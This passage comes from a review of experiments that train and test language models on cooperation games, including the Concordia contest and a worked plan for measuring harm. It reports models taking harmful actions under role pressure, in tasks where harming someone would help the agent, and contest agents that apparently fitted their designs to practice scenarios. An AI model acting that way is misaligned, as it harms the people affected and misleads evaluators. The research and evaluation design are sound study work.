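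Named fictional characters remained a problem. With a character left out of training, even the model rewarded for reasoning scored 0.167, compared with 0.045 without pressure. A generic fictional villain had almost no effect on it.

It is unclear how much the reward for moral moves mattered. Gemma-2-27B cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, so only 10 of 3,040 training answers qualified for that reward. Otherwise the model learned from its own points, and training on those had given almost no protection in the first experiment. Singh suggests that a few well-directed rewards may be enough, but concedes that rare rewards with no moral content might have worked too. The larger experiment also did not include a selfish model trained with the same personas, a comparison that would help show whether those 10 answers made the difference.

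Training with either moral reward also lowered the largest model's accuracy on 200 questions about right and wrong, from 78% to 66.5%. When the reward was the model's own points, its accuracy was 77.5%. Moral rewards can apparently make a model worse at judging what is wrong even when it gets better at refusing a bad role.

Without pressure, the benefits were slight. The largest model's score improved by less than 0.02, and the 9B model's got slightly worse. Singh's results are therefore compatible with the finding in *Pedagogical Games* that pairwise games did not reduce harmful actions elsewhere. Training on the prisoner's dilemma may help a model resist pressure without changing its behavior much when there is no pressure.

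### Strangers with their own habits

A single choice in a story leaves out most of what makes cooperation difficult, such as persuading people, keeping agreements and noticing that a partner has changed. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes a contest that tested these skills. Concordia is a text simulation in which a program, the game master, describes events and decides what follows from each action. In the contest's scenarios, language-model agents haggled over fruit, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, agreed on a pub with friends and played small games on a reality show.

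The 25 teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked their agents on unseen ones with different places, times and partners. Each scenario used either resident or visitor mode. In resident mode, most of the players were copies of the agent being tested, which showed whether they could keep cooperating when a few outsiders were present. In visitor mode, the agent was in the minority and had to work out how the others behaved. A model trained only by self-play might do well as a resident and badly as a visitor, so a trainer should test both.

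The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents clearly did better than a simple agent designed to act rationally. Scores were typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests they had fitted their designs to those scenarios.

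Every team in the contest used the same unmodified model, Gemma 2 9B, and wrote only the software around it, so the results don't show what fine-tuning can do. Some agents also lost track of the task, which lowers a cooperation score even if the agent is willing to cooperate. Before using scenarios like these, a trainer should check that the model can explain the rules and say which actions would help the group.

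### Cooperative company

Hu and colleagues tested whether an agent that cooperates among cooperative players has changed or is only responding to its surroundings. After ten rounds of their public goods game, they had each agent play a single round with nine strangers. They removed the programs that always contributed and let the agent keep only a short summary of its beliefs.

Agents from groups with one or two of these programs gave no significantly larger share than agents from groups with none. The choice of model mattered much more. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed generous and GPT-4.1 gave very little, although GPT-4.1 gave more if it had played in public alongside two of the programs. Hu and colleagues conclude that cooperative surroundings changed the agents' behaviour mostly while those surroundings lasted.

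The test can't fully support that conclusion, though it is plausible. The last round changed the partners, the history and the length of the game at once. Even a player that sincerely reciprocates has reason to give less to strangers it will never meet again. Since the experiment didn't change the model's weights, only the summary could carry a new norm into the last round.

The researchers also counted words in the agents' reasoning. As the number of cooperative programs rose from zero to two, words about risk fell from 0.83 to 0.80 per 100 characters, while words about cooperation stayed at 1.75. They interpret this as agents feeling safer without becoming more moral. The drop in risk words is statistically significant but tiny, so the choices in the last round are better evidence.

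The same design would be more informative for a fine-tuned model, because its weights could retain the change. A trainer could let the model play among cooperators, then start a new conversation with partners who defect and no summary. Any cooperation in the first round would have to come from the weights or the new prompt.

### A worked test plan

Suppose a trainer wants to know whether numerical public goods games make a model less harmful in ordinary tasks. The plan has five conditions:

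1. The untrained model.
2. The untrained model with instructions to consider everyone affected.
3. A model trained on arithmetic questions about the same payoffs, with no choices to make.
4. A model trained on the games and rewarded for its own points in each round.
5. A model trained on the games and rewarded for the group's total.

The three trained conditions use the same number of examples and training steps. Each has eight runs with different random seeds, or 24 in total. The trainer writes down the following limits before starting:

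| Test | Measure | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| New payoffs | Right moves in 200 games, half of which make contributing wasteful | Below 90% in either half |
| Swapped labels | Difference in contributions between the two labellings | More than 5 percentage points |
| New stories | Right choices in 200 stories without numbers | No better than the arithmetic model |
| New opponents | Contributions beside free-riders and beside contributors | A difference of more than 10 points |
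| New games | Right moves in stag hunts and common-pool games | No better than the arithmetic model |
| Ordinary tasks | Harmful actions in 300 tasks where harming someone would help the agent | A reduction too small to be useful |

The limit for new opponents follows from the target, because a player who cares only about the group's total should contribute even when others free-ride. Training for reciprocity would require a different reward and the opposite limit.

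The number of tasks matters as well as the number of runs. In Singh's larger experiment, average scores barely differed between training runs, but scores varied widely between stories. If a model takes a harmful action in about 20% of tasks, a trainer who tests it on 300 tasks can estimate that rate with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. If measured rates differ between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, eight runs per condition give a 95% confidence interval of about 3.2 points either way for the difference between two conditions. The trainer would then detect a true reduction of 5 points about 87% of the time. If a pilot shows a standard deviation of 6 points instead, the trainer needs about 32 runs per condition for the same precision.

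Say that 5 points is the smallest reduction worth having. The trainer compares the cooperative model with both the arithmetic model and the selfish one:

- If the reduction is 6 points, the interval runs from 2.8 to 9.2. The result is a pass if this holds for both comparisons.
- If it is 1 point, the interval runs from −2.2 to 4.2. That excludes a useful effect, so the training has failed even if the model cooperates perfectly in every game.
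- If it is 3 points, the interval runs from −0.2 to 6.2 and settles nothing. The trainer can add a second batch of runs, whose size the plan should fix in advance.

The training may have failed even if the model passes the test on harmful actions. If the model completes over 5 percentage points fewer tasks than the arithmetic model, it may be causing less harm only because it does less. If the instructions in the second condition work just as well, the training wasn't worth doing. The trainer should also repeat the 300 tasks with points, rounds and other game-like cues added. If harmful actions fall only in that version, the model has learned how to behave in games, and the cooperation has not carried over.
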